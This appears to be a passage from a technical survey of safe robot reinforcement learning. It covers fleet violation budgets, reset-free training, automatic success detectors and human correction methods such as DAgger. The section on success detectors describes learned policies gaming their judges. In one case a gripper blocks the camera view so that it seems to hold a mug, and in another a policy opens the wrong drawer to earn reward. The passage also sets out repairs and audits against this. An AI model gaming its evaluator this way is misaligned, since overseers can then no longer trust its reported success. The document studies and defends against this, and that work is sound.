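A small cost budget per episode can still permit many accidents over many episodes. If the cost is 1 when an episode includes a violation and 0 otherwise, the expected cost without discounting is the probability of a violation, so a budget of 0.001 allows violations in 0.1% of episodes.

A robot that finishes an episode every four minutes completes 120 in an eight-hour day and has a violation about once every eight days. A team with one robot might consider this rare. A fleet of 96 such robots completes 24 episodes a minute:

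$$24 \times 60 \times 8 = 11{,}520 \text{ episodes a day}, \qquad 11{,}520 \times 0.001 \approx 11.5 \text{ violations a day}$$

The fleet has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through a day without a violation. If one violation in a hundred injures someone, an injury will occur about every nine days.

Designers can set a violation limit for the whole fleet and derive the limit per episode from it. If the fleet may have at most one violation in a year of 250 working days, the allowed probability of a violation per episode must be about 1 in 2.9 million, nearly 3,000 times stricter than 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that a policy meets this limit, the fleet would need to run about 8.6 million episodes without a violation, which would take three years with the same policy.

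But if a learning fleet updates its policy every night, each version gets at most 11,520 episodes of testing. A version that completes them all without a violation could still plausibly have a true violation rate of 0.026%, which would mean about three violations a day if it stayed in use.

The daily average also does not show how violations cluster. The 96 robots share a policy and tend to make the same mistakes, so their violations are not independent. An update that raised the violation rate to 5% would cause 576 violations in one day. A fleet therefore needs a limit on total violations that stops every robot when it is reached, as well as a budget for each episode.

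## Learning without a person to reset the scene

Most learning methods for physical robots assume that a person restores the scene after every episode. For example, As and colleagues leave learning without resets to future work, and the safe exploration method of Wendl and colleagues trains in episodes that end with a reset. Reset-free learning aims to remove most of this labour by having the robot learn to restore the scene itself and call a person only when it gets stuck.

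### What resets cost

Reinforcement learning improves a policy through many attempts from similar starting points, and on hardware a person usually has to reset the scene between attempts. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) put the usual interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps, so a run of a million steps needs 1,000 to 10,000 resets. If each reset takes 30 seconds, that is 8 to 83 hours of human work, while a robot taking ten steps a second needs 28 hours for the steps themselves. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) see the main bottleneck as the time when data collection stops completely because the robot is waiting for a person.

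Some laboratories build the reset into their equipment. *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning* (Gupta, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier projects with robot hands in which a scripted second arm or separate motors put the object back. Engineers have to design such equipment for each task.

Removing the resets alone does not work. Eysenbach and colleagues showed this with a simulated robot that had to swing a hanging ball into a cup and earned a reward for as long as the ball stayed there. Without resets, the robot caught the ball and then kept it in the cup to earn the maximum reward, so it never learned to swing the ball in reliably from below.

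Sharma, Xu and colleagues found that lengthening the interval between resets from 1,000 to 200,000 steps sharply reduced the performance of both a simulated cheetah that runs and a simulated fish that swims to targets. A small change to how the algorithm estimated future rewards solved the problem for the cheetah, which can run in one direction forever, but not for the fish, which has to leave a target before it can practise reaching it again.

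### Leave No Trace

Eysenbach and colleagues train two policies that take turns. The forward policy does the task, and the reset policy learns to return the robot and the objects to their starting state. The reset policy also provides a safety check. Before the robot carries out an action $a$ in state $s$, the software estimates the return $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ that the reset policy would earn afterwards. The action goes ahead only if

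$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}$$

If $Q_{\text{reset}}$ for a proposed action is too low, the software cancels the action and hands control to the reset policy. "Leave No Trace" calls this an early abort. If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is roughly the chance that the robot can get back to its starting state.

Suppose the kitchen robot is learning to slide a mug from the middle of a table to a coaster near the edge. The reset policy pulls the mug back to the middle. After some practice, the estimates might look like this:

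| Distance from the edge after the push | Estimated chance of getting the mug back |
|---|---|
| 20 cm | 95% |
| 10 cm | 80% |
| 5 cm | 50% |
| 2 cm | 15% |

The software cancels any push that would leave the reset policy with less than a 40% chance of success. When the mug is 7 centimetres from the edge, the forward policy proposes a 5-centimetre push, which would leave it 2 centimetres from the edge. The reset policy has a 15% chance of success there, so the software cancels the push before the arm moves, and the reset policy pulls the mug back. This also gives the reset policy practice near the edge. If its chance of success at 2 centimetres later rises to 45%, the software will allow the same push.

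A threshold of 40% allows a large risk of losing the mug. That risk is acceptable for a plastic cup but not for a wine glass. Raising the threshold to 99% would protect the glass, but an untrained reset policy could rarely meet it, so the robot would hardly move the glass and would learn very little.

Like a safety critic, the reset policy needs examples of danger, so the robot learns where the edge is partly by pushing mugs over it. To make the policy's value estimates less erratic, Eysenbach and colleagues trained 20 neural networks and, in most experiments, aborted if any of them gave a value below the threshold. With a single network, the robot failed to learn a pushing task and still needed many manual resets.

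The robot asks for a manual reset after the reset policy has failed a set number of times. In the pushing task, asking after one failure cut manual resets by 64% compared with resetting after every episode. Allowing four attempts cut them by about 86%, but lowered the reward by up to a quarter. In a small grid world, raising the abort threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without lengthening training.

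These experiments all took place in simulation, where the software had the exact position of each object. A real robot would have to use its cameras to determine whether the mug was back in place. The method also treats every manual reset as equally bad, though Eysenbach and colleagues point out that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

Fewer manual resets should reduce the risk to people because they would enter the robot's workspace less often. But the reset policy also learns by trial and error, so in each cycle the robot makes two attempts that could break something.

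### Tasks that reset one another

Some tasks set up others. In MT-Opt, for example, robots lifted an object and then practised placing it. Gupta, Yu and colleagues extended this idea to a four-fingered hand on a robot arm, which learned to turn an object in its palm.

The hand often drops the object at first. The team therefore trained separate policies for moving the object to the middle of the table, lifting it, flipping it into the palm and turning it there. A task graph, which a person writes in advance, selects the next task based on the current state of the scene. If the hand drops the object or fails to lift it, the robot centres the object and tries the later tasks again, so each failure gives it practice at another task.

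The system trained for more than 60 hours without interruption, which also required a sturdy hand. The team reports that the hand can run for more than 100 hours in contact-heavy tasks before anything breaks.

The chain can be slow to start. If centring succeeds 80% of the time and lifting and flipping 50% each, only one pass in five reaches the task the robot is supposed to learn. The graph also covers only the situations its designer included. If the object is on the table, the robot returns to centring it, but if the object rolled onto the floor, the robot would need a task for retrieving it.

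### Two measures of success

Sharma, Xu and colleagues define reset-free learning formally. Someone sets up the scene once, and the robot then acts continuously, with either no further resets or very rare ones. The paper proposes two measures. The first, deployed performance, adds up the gap between the best possible policy $\pi^*$ and the robot's current best policy $\pi_t$ at every step of training:

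$$\mathbb{D} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \big(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big)$$

A lower value is better. Each $J$ is the expected return of a policy from the normal starting state, so this measures how quickly the robot learns a good policy. The second, continuing performance, is the average reward that the robot collects while learning:

$$\mathbb{C} = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h} r_t\right]$$

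For a cleaning robot, the first measure depends on how well it could clean a messy home with what it has learned so far. The second depends on how clean the home stays while the robot learns. Residents living with the robot during training would care more about the second. Neither measure counts broken plates unless the designer includes them in the reward.

A method can earn high reward during training and still produce a poor final policy. The EARL benchmark contains six simulated tasks with resets only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. In one, a gripper moves a mug to one of four coasters. On this task, ordinary reinforcement learning, with no policy for undoing the task, earned the highest average reward during training, but its final policy earned only 32% of the maximum score. The gripper tended to stay at a goal after reaching it, which earned reward but provided little practice.

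All the reset-free methods failed or nearly failed to insert a peg into a hole, a task that ordinary learning with frequent resets solved every time. Without resets, the peg got stuck around the goal box, and the gripper in the mug task drifted into the corners of the table. But when reset-free practice worked, it produced policies that coped better with varied starting positions. When the mug task started from random positions, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance, while two reset-free policies lost 2% and 14.3%.

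### Returning to states that a person has shown

A reset policy can aim for states other than the original starting state. In *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahmad and Finn (2022) train a backward policy to reach states like those in a few human demonstrations. The demonstrations cover the task from start to end, so the forward policy practises from both hard and easy positions. In a peg-insertion task, some attempts might begin with the peg on the table and others with it almost in the hole.

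MEDAL trains a classifier to distinguish states in the demonstrations from states that the backward policy visits. If the classifier gives a state a probability $C(s)$ of coming from a demonstration, the backward policy receives the reward $-\log(1 - C(s))$. The reward is about 0.1 for a probability of 10% and 2.3 for 90%, so the policy learns to move towards states like those in the demonstrations.

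The table shows the final policies' average scores on three EARL tasks, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Method | Mug to coaster | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backward policy | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Backward policy returns to the start | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Backward policy seeks unfamiliar states | 96% | 54% | 0% |
| MEDAL | 98% | 100% | 40% |
| Frequent resets | 80% | 100% | 100% |

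MEDAL's 40% is a rough figure, an average over five training runs with a standard error of 16 percentage points. A later paper, *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024), reports a method that matches or outperforms training with frequent resets on both the door and the peg.

There is also some evidence from real robots. In *Self-Improving Robots* (2023), robots start from a few demonstrations, infer the reward from them, and practise doing and undoing a task. Practice improved the success rate by 30–70% over behavioural cloning on the demonstrations alone.

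### Irreversible states and requests for help

Most reset-free methods assume that the robot can always return to its starting states. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) drop this assumption in *When to Ask for Help*. They call a state reversible if some sequence of the robot's own actions can lead from it back to the starting states, and irreversible otherwise. Whether a state is reversible depends on the robot, because dropping a mug on the floor is irreversible for an arm bolted to a table but not for a mobile robot that can reach the floor.

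A reversible action can still be harmful. Eysenbach and colleagues reason that reversible actions are safe because the robot can always undo them, but this holds only if the description of the state includes everything that matters. If a robot knocks a kettle against someone's arm and then puts it back, a reset policy that tracks only the kettle would count this as a success.

Repeated failure to reset is one sign of an irreversible state, but it wastes time and may only mean that the reset policy is still poor. Another method learns which of two states usually comes first. If a change happens in only one direction, such as a mug falling off a table, it is probably irreversible. This method needs no human labels, but in Xie and colleagues' tests with a mug and a peg, it required many more manual resets than their own system, PAINT.

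PAINT trains a classifier on human labels to recognise irreversible states. It needs few labels because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. Suppose the robot has run for 25,000 steps and a mug has fallen from the table to the floor. A person looks at step 12,500 and sees the mug still on the table, so it fell later. The person then checks step 18,750 and keeps halving the remaining range, finding the exact step in about 15 checks. The software labels all the other steps.

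PAINT uses the labels to give every irreversible state a reward lower than any the task can produce, so the policy learns to avoid these states. It also uses them to decide when to request a reset, stopping when the classifier estimates less than a 50% chance that the current state is reversible. The request therefore usually comes after the mug has fallen. Some imitation-learning methods request help earlier, when the estimated risk is high, and have a person show the robot what to do.

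| Simulated task | Irreversible state | Requests for a reset | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a mug | Mug outside a marked area | 80 | 1,021 |
| Inserting a peg | Peg off the table | 124 | 2,083 |
| Running at a set speed | Figure on its back | About 750 | 8,748 |

The requests in the first two tasks came roughly once every 25,000 steps, or every 42 minutes for a robot that moves ten times a second. They also became rarer as training went on. Resetting every 1,000 steps over a three-million-step run would take 3,000 resets.

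Labeling probably takes more time than resetting. At 30 seconds each, the 124 resets in the peg task would take about an hour, while the 2,083 labels would take nearly six hours at 10 seconds each. The total is still far less than the 25 hours that 3,000 resets would take.

Real robots may need help more often than simulated ones. Xie and colleagues tested PAINT only in simulation and hoped that future work would test such methods on hardware. In Fang and colleagues' six-hour run on a real arm, a person had to restore the scene about once every 12 minutes.

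PAINT would need changing for use in a kitchen. After requesting a reset, the robot can take random actions until help arrives, which gives the classifier more examples of irreversible states. Removing this step made learning less efficient in a simulated maze. But on hardware, the arm would be moving at random as a person approached, perhaps beside broken glass, so it would be safer for the robot to stop moving before anyone comes near.

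The classifier can also miss an irreversible state, particularly if such states first appear late in training. The robot might then practise for hours with nothing in its gripper. This only wastes time if a mug has rolled away, but a puddle on the floor needs someone to deal with it sooner. The robot should therefore also call for help if it makes no progress for a fixed time.

### Recovery from one demonstration

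A robot can also get stuck during an attempt, for example when a plug catches on the rim of a socket. In some training methods, a person watches and steers the arm free. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replace that person with geometric rules. Their system, AutoSERL, trains on real arms that hold one object and bring it into contact with another.

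A person first records one demonstration and marks two points on it. The first is a safe position before contact, and the second is a position where the object is in stable contact with its target. During practice, three rules apply:

1. If the gripper strays more than 2 centimetres from a short section of the demonstrated path, the software moves it to the nearest point on that section. It skips this correction if the point lies behind the gripper, so that the arm does not go back over old ground. The section advances along the path as the episode continues.
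2. If the gripper makes less than 5 millimetres of progress along the path in 20 steps while it is between the two marked points, the software treats it as stuck. It moves the gripper back to the safe point and replays the demonstration up to the contact point.
3. Once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten interventions in an episode, the software turns off both rules for the rest of training. Liu and colleagues used this rule only when the starting position stayed the same.

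The policy learns from both the corrected movements and its own. The table's first column gives the training time after which AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 test episodes. The second gives the time that a method with human interventions and 20 demonstrations needed to do the same. The last gives the results of a method with 20 demonstrations and no interventions after the same training time as AutoSERL.

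| Task | AutoSERL | Human interventions | Successes without interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 min | 6 min | 20 of 50 |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 min | 8 min | 0 of 50 |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 min | 48 min | 0 of 50 |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 min | 60 min | 6 of 50 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 min | 70 min | 0 of 50 |
| Pulling a drawer with a hook | 45 min | 45 min | 0 of 50 |

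After fifty successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The comparison with human interventions also depends on how skilled and attentive the person was. Still, the gap between the first and last columns is too large to attribute to luck.

When the team kept the first rule but removed the second, the robot did worse than with no rules, because the corrections could lead it into positions where it got stuck. In the drawer task, performance got worse late in training if the corrections never stopped.

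The rules use only the gripper's position, so the gripper could drop the spoon and still follow the path perfectly. The demonstrated path also avoids only obstacles that were there during the recording, so it does not protect a person who later reaches across it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one demonstration is not enough for tasks that can fail in many ways.

AutoSERL also needed a person during training, to label each success by hand. The paper does not describe how the scene was reset between episodes. For a plug, a scripted movement could pull it out and carry it back to the start.

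### Tasks that still need a person

A robot can practise without help when a task only moves solid objects that stay within reach. It can open the door it has closed or pull out the peg it has inserted. Undoing the task may even be easier, since removing a peg takes less precision than inserting one.

Pouring is harder to undo. To practise filling a glass from a jug repeatedly, the robot would have to pour the water back through the jug's narrower opening, which is a different skill. If each pour spills 2% of the water, only about 36% remains after 50 pours. The robot would then need a cloth to wipe the rest off the counter or floor, and more water to refill the jug.

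A robot cannot undo cutting or breaking, so it needs a new cucumber or glass for each attempt, and somebody has to supply it and clear away the pieces. A dispenser could deliver the cucumbers. Broken glass also puts the person who clears it at risk.

These tasks also violate the algorithms' assumptions. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that the robot can return from at least one state with the maximum reward, and Xie and colleagues assume that the best policy visits only reversible states. In cutting, success is irreversible. The reset policy could not restore the cucumber, so early aborts would stop every cut. PAINT's penalty would similarly teach the robot to leave the cucumber whole. Designers would have to exempt the intended cut while still penalising a cut in the tablecloth, which requires the robot to tell the two apart.

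A robot learning to clear a kitchen counter can reset the scene by moving dirty dishes from the sink back to the counter, but few residents would want it to. It could instead wait for them to make the next mess. Sharma, Xu and colleagues suggest rubbish sorting as a job where ordinary use resets the scene this way. Because the wait can be long, Herzog and colleagues collected most of their data in classrooms where people rearranged the rubbish.

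## Judging success automatically, and how robots exploit the judge

A robot that resets its own scene still needs its successful attempts identified, and with AutoSERL a person labelled each success by hand. A success detector can replace the person, but its errors then enter the training data, and the policy can learn to trigger the detector without doing the task.

### Four ways to judge an attempt

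**Hand-built sensors** measure the outcome directly. Google's grasping arms, for example, checked how far their fingers had closed. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists others, such as thermal cameras that track liquids and accelerometers that register a door's movement. Engineers have to install such equipment for every new task, and it may measure the wrong thing. When Singh and colleagues rewarded an arm only for bringing its gripper to the right position, it moved there in a straight line and failed to drape its cloth over a box.

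**Image classifiers** learn from pictures of successes and failures. Singh and colleagues use the logarithm of the classifier's success probability as the reward. A picture with a 90% success probability gets a reward of about −0.1, and one with a 1% probability gets about −4.6.

**Predicted steps to completion** need no pictures of failure. In a recorded demonstration, the number of steps left before the goal is known at every moment, so a model can learn to predict it. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, turn this prediction into a reward:

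$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g)$$

where $d(o, g)$ is the predicted number of steps from camera image $o$ to goal $g$. If an action cuts the prediction from 40 steps to 37, the robot earns 3. If it drops a peg and the prediction jumps from 10 to 60, it loses 50. The episode counts as a success once the prediction falls to a very small number.

The team found this more reliable than training the model to answer yes or no. In one set of tasks, practice that added 10% to the robot's time raised the success rate from 45% to 75%, while eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. An operator watched several robots and could still end an episode by hand.

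Vision-language models compare images with a written instruction, so one model can judge many tasks. VLAC (2025) estimates how much progress the robot made between two images and whether the task is finished. TOPReward (2026) uses the probability that a general-purpose model assigns to the answer that the task is complete, without task-specific training. Robometer and RoboReward (both 2026) were trained on large collections of robot episodes. Robometer estimates progress and the chance of success at each frame, and RoboReward scores the whole episode from 1 to 5.

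*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging robots. It finds that the fewer resources a judgment takes and the more often a robot can request it, the weaker a high score is as evidence that the robot completed its task.

### Accuracy before and during training

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 episodes with scores checked by a person. On a five-point scale, their own best model was off by an average of 0.67 points, GPT-5 mini by 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for robotics, by 0.91. The general-purpose models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Accuracy also depended heavily on the setting. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on one collection of episodes and 1.37 on another.

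The team then let a real arm learn two tasks with different judges. Each figure is a success rate over 20 trials:

| Judge during training | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Some of the errors were obvious. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed, and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. It also gave full marks when the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel.

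In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy on held-out episodes correlated strongly (0.83) with the success of the policy it trained. Held-out accuracy is therefore a useful guide, but a judge with high accuracy can still have a serious fault. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with Robometer as the judge. Before training, Robometer had an 85% chance of scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, compared with 50% for guessing.

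In about 17% of those failures, the arm had opened the upper drawer instead. The figure was 54% for these failures, barely better than guessing, and works out at about 91% for the others. Most failures involved little progress and were easy to recognise, so they hid the difficult cases in the overall figure.

In a second study, which pooled episodes from before and after training, the overall figure was still 81%. But Robometer scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 37% of the time.

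### When successes are rare

A detector's accuracy also means less when the robot seldom succeeds. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that a detector accepts, and specificity is the share of failures that it rejects. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$, the share of accepted episodes that are real successes is

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - p)}$$

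Suppose both are 95%. The table applies this to 1,000 episodes at each of the success rates of AutoRT's three controllers:

| Controller | Success rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Accepted episodes that are real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 | 4.7% | 45 of 47 | 48 of 953 | 48% |
| Grasping script | 21% | 200 of 210 | 40 of 790 | 83% |
| Teleoperation | 82% | 779 of 820 | 9 of 180 | 99% |

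A robot that succeeds 4.7% of the time and imitates the episodes the detector accepts would copy more failures than successes. For 95% of the accepted episodes to be real successes, the detector would need to reject about 99.75% of failures. The 96-robot fleet in *Learning from Fleet Experience* avoids this problem because operators label each outcome.

The detector would also report a success rate of 9%, almost double the true one. If training then led the policy towards failures that look like successes, lowering specificity to 80%, the reported rate would rise to about 24%. Developers watching that rate would think the robot was improving, although its skill had not changed.

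### How a policy finds the detector's mistakes

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure of success without doing the task it stands for. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) illustrates this with a cleaning robot. In its example, one room is worth 3 and two others are worth 1 each, but the measure counts every room as 1. The robot therefore scores higher for cleaning the two minor rooms (2) than for cleaning only the valuable one (1), even though the valuable room is worth more than the other two combined.

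A policy does not need to understand the detector to exploit it. A kitchen robot learning to pick up a mug could get there in four steps:

1. The robot varies its movements. Most attempts fail and score low.
2. In one attempt, the gripper happens to stop between the camera and the mug. From that angle it seems to be holding the mug, and the detector accepts the attempt.
3. Training makes the movements in that attempt more likely, exactly as it would after a real success.
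4. The robot repeats the trick, refines it and fills its data with more examples.

People can make the same mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which a person judged from a single camera view whether a robot was holding an object. The robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object.

A policy can also improve at the task and at fooling the detector at the same time. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result for training that penalises a policy for moving far from its starting behaviour. If $p_i$ is the initial share of outcome $i$ and $r_i$ is its score, the best policy under that penalty produces the outcome with a share proportional to

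$$p_i \, e^{r_i/\beta}$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to where it started.

Suppose an arm opens the right drawer in 17% of attempts, opens the wrong one in 14% and achieves nothing in 69%. The detector scores these outcomes 0.8, 0.75 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.5. After training, the right drawer's share rises to 34% and the wrong drawer's to 25%. The wrong drawer's share rises despite its lower score because both drawers replace attempts that achieve nothing. If the detector had scored the wrong drawer at 0.2, its share would have fallen to 10%, and the right drawer's would have risen to 40%.

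The simulated experiments followed this pattern. Training with Robometer raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training with the simulator's exact measure of completion raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, an increase within the margin of error.

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row:

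| Judge during training | Right drawer opened | Task failed, wrong drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's exact measure | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The policies had learned the behaviour in simulation, so the trials show only that it carries over to hardware. Evidence that robots learn such behaviour on hardware is less direct. Singh and colleagues trained a real arm on three tasks with a classifier that stayed fixed during training, and the arm failed all ten test attempts at each task. They do not describe how each policy failed, but the fixes that worked were designed to remove the classifier's false positives.

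### Repairs

The first fix is to keep training the classifier while the robot practices, using images the robot collects as examples of failure. If the robot finds a camera angle that fools the classifier, images from that angle are soon labeled as failures in the training data. This also labels the robot's real successes as failures, so people usually need to supply many pictures of success to compensate.

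Singh and colleagues therefore added questions for a person. At regular intervals, the robot showed the person the new image with the highest predicted chance of success and asked whether it really was one. Only images that the classifier rates highly can be false positives, so these questions target the errors that the policy is exploiting. Each run used 25 to 75 questions over one and a half to four hours. The table shows success rates over ten trials:

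| Task | Fixed classifier | Policy's images as failures | Questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Placing a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Ten successes in a row are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence, but the gap between those results and the fixed classifier's zeros is too large to be chance.

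Large reward models also need examples of failure in their training data, but most public robot data consists of successes. Lee and colleagues created failure examples by pairing successful videos with instructions the robot had not carried out, and by cutting videos short. Without these examples, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

More cameras help when a robot's trick fools the judge from only one viewpoint. In one of Ghasemipour and colleagues' episodes, a part began to slip from the gripper. The slip was barely visible to one wrist camera and invisible to the others, but the model's prediction changed at once.

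A second detector can help even more if it makes different mistakes. Suppose an episode counts as a success only when two detectors accept it, each with 95% sensitivity and specificity. If their errors are independent and the true success rate is 4.7%, 95% of the accepted episodes are real successes, compared with 48% for one detector. But detectors often share a weakness. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, RoboReward's larger model also raised wrong-drawer failures, by 11.6 points, so pairing it with Robometer would probably not have solved the problem.

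Wan and colleagues propose keeping a panel of detectors out of training and using it only to check the results. They divide the improvement measured by the panel by the improvement measured by the training detector. If the training detector measures a rise from 20% to 60% and the panel measures a rise from 20% to 30%, the ratio is 0.25, so the panel confirms only a quarter of the apparent gain. They also warn that an error margin calculated on earlier episodes stops being valid once training changes the policy.

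People therefore need to audit accepted episodes repeatedly. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% are false successes, an auditor would have to check 59 at random and find that all of them are real. Random checks measure the error rate, while checks of the highest-scoring episodes are better for finding new ways to fool the judge. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) looks for these exploits before the policy runs, by generating situations that the reward model rates highly and asking a person about them. This reduced false positives in a simple simulated navigation task.

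Developers can also use Luo and colleagues' explanation to predict, before training, whether a robot will exploit the judge. They run the initial policy, sort its failures by type and see whether any type scores above the outcomes it would replace. The predictions held in all nine studies. For instance, the team predicted that Robometer would reward stacking the wrong cube in one of three versions of a block-stacking task. Training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that version and did not raise it in the other two.

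The fix changes the images that Robometer scores. Software re-renders each episode with every object the instruction doesn't name in its original place, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looks like progress. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the right drawer in 18.3% of trials and failed by opening the wrong one in 10.8%. Re-rendering is easy in a simulator, which records the position of every object, but much harder with a real camera image of a cluttered kitchen.

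### Damage that a success detector ignores

A perfectly accurate success detector can still reward a dangerous attempt. If the task is to clear the table, the detector will count an attempt as a success when the robot puts every plate in the sink, even if it knocks over a glass on the way.

Current systems commonly score only whether the robot reached the goal. In Wang, Li and colleagues' *Learning while Deploying* (2026), 16 two-armed robots learned tasks that included brewing tea and mixing cocktails, with a reward of 1 if an episode ended in success and 0 otherwise. The average success rate of 95% does not measure how often a robot spilled something along the way. RoboReward's scale rates only the final state, and the prompt for checking its training labels includes an instruction to ignore objects that the task does not need. This makes sense for judging the task, but it also means ignoring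 the glass next to the plates.

Luo and colleagues' results show that such a score can miss side effects. They also counted all attempts in which the arm opened the wrong drawer, including successful ones. With Robometer, successes rose by about 10 points, but successes without this side effect rose by only about 5. With the simulator's exact measure, the figures were about 14 and 10. All four numbers are uncertain by several points, but even an exact measure of the goal does not seem to discourage side effects.

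The re-rendering repair has the same limitation. It hides the movement of the wrong object so that the robot earns no reward for it. If the robot knocked over a glass, the software would show the glass upright in the images that Robometer scores.

Side effects need a separate score. One method is to write rules and measure how close the robot came to breaking them, or by how much it broke them. If no object except the plates may move more than 3 centimetres, a glass that moves 1 centimetre leaves a margin of 2, and one that moves 10 centimetres gives a margin of −7. Checking the rule throughout the episode also catches a glass that the robot knocks over and then stands up again. SafeManip, by Wan and colleagues, checks safety rules over time and records when each violation began and how long it lasted. It works on recorded simulations, where the software has exact information about the scene.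 A real robot would have to estimate this from its cameras.

Vision-language models could judge danger more broadly. ASIMOV, a benchmark based on real injury reports, tests whether they recognise dangerous situations in text and video. Wan and colleagues report that, across benchmarks that score safety separately from success, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

A policy can exploit a side-effect score in the reward, just as it can exploit a safety critic. If the score measures how far each visible glass has moved, a glass that falls out of the camera's view might count as not having moved. The penalty also has to allow harmless movements, since a robot often has to move a glass to reach a plate.

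Accidents are usually rarer than successes, so false alarms are an even bigger problem. Suppose a robot knocks something over in 1% of episodes, and a detector again has 95% sensitivity and specificity. In 1,000 episodes it would flag about 59, of which only 9 or 10 would be real accidents. The detector is too unreliable to penalize the robot automatically, but a person could review the 59 flagged clips rather than all 1,000, though the detector would still miss about one accident in 20.

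## Human interventions as correction and as training data

A success detector evaluates an attempt after it ends, which is too late to save a glass that falls halfway through. A person watching the robot can take over sooner, and a recording of the takeover also shows what the robot should have done. The same person has to both prevent harm and produce training data, and the two jobs can require takeovers at different moments.

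### Compounding error and DAgger

Cloned policies tend to fail through small mistakes that lead to larger ones. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put a bound on the damage. Each step of an episode has a cost between 0 and 1, and $J$ now stands for the total expected cost, so lower is better. If a policy $\pi$ differs from the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert meets, then over $T$ steps

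$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

$T$ is squared because the policy can make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps, and that mistake can put it in unfamiliar scenes where it goes wrong for up to $T$ further steps. Suppose the kitchen robot moves ten times a second for 30 seconds, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1%. If its mistakes never led to others, it would make 0.3 per episode on average. If the first mistake ruined every later step, an average of about 41 of the 300 steps would go wrong, compared with the bound of 90.

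Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and a policy trains on the recordings.
2. The policy runs, and software records the situations it reaches. In early rounds, the expert may choose some of the actions.
3. The expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken.
4. A new policy trains on all the data so far, and the cycle returns to step 2.

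After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies, up to a constant,

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on the situations from all rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With $u = 5$ and $\epsilon_N$ = 0.1%, the extra cost is at most about 1.5 instead of 90. This comparison flatters DAgger somewhat, because a policy's own situations are messier than the expert's and $\epsilon_N$ will usually be larger than $\epsilon$.

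The value of $u$ matters more. It is small if the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, but Ross and colleagues note that it can be as large as $T$, and then the guarantee is no better than for cloning. Irreversible states, such as a broken glass, fall into this case because the expert cannot recover from them.

### HG-DAgger: the person decides when to take over

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, where a crash does no damage. On hardware, a crash can do damage, because a half-trained policy moves a real machine while the expert labels its actions. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that the labels can also get worse. The expert gets no feedback if the machine never carries out their choices. If control switches at random from step to step, the machine seems to respond late, and people overcorrect, much as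 pilots sometimes do when they try to steady an aircraft.

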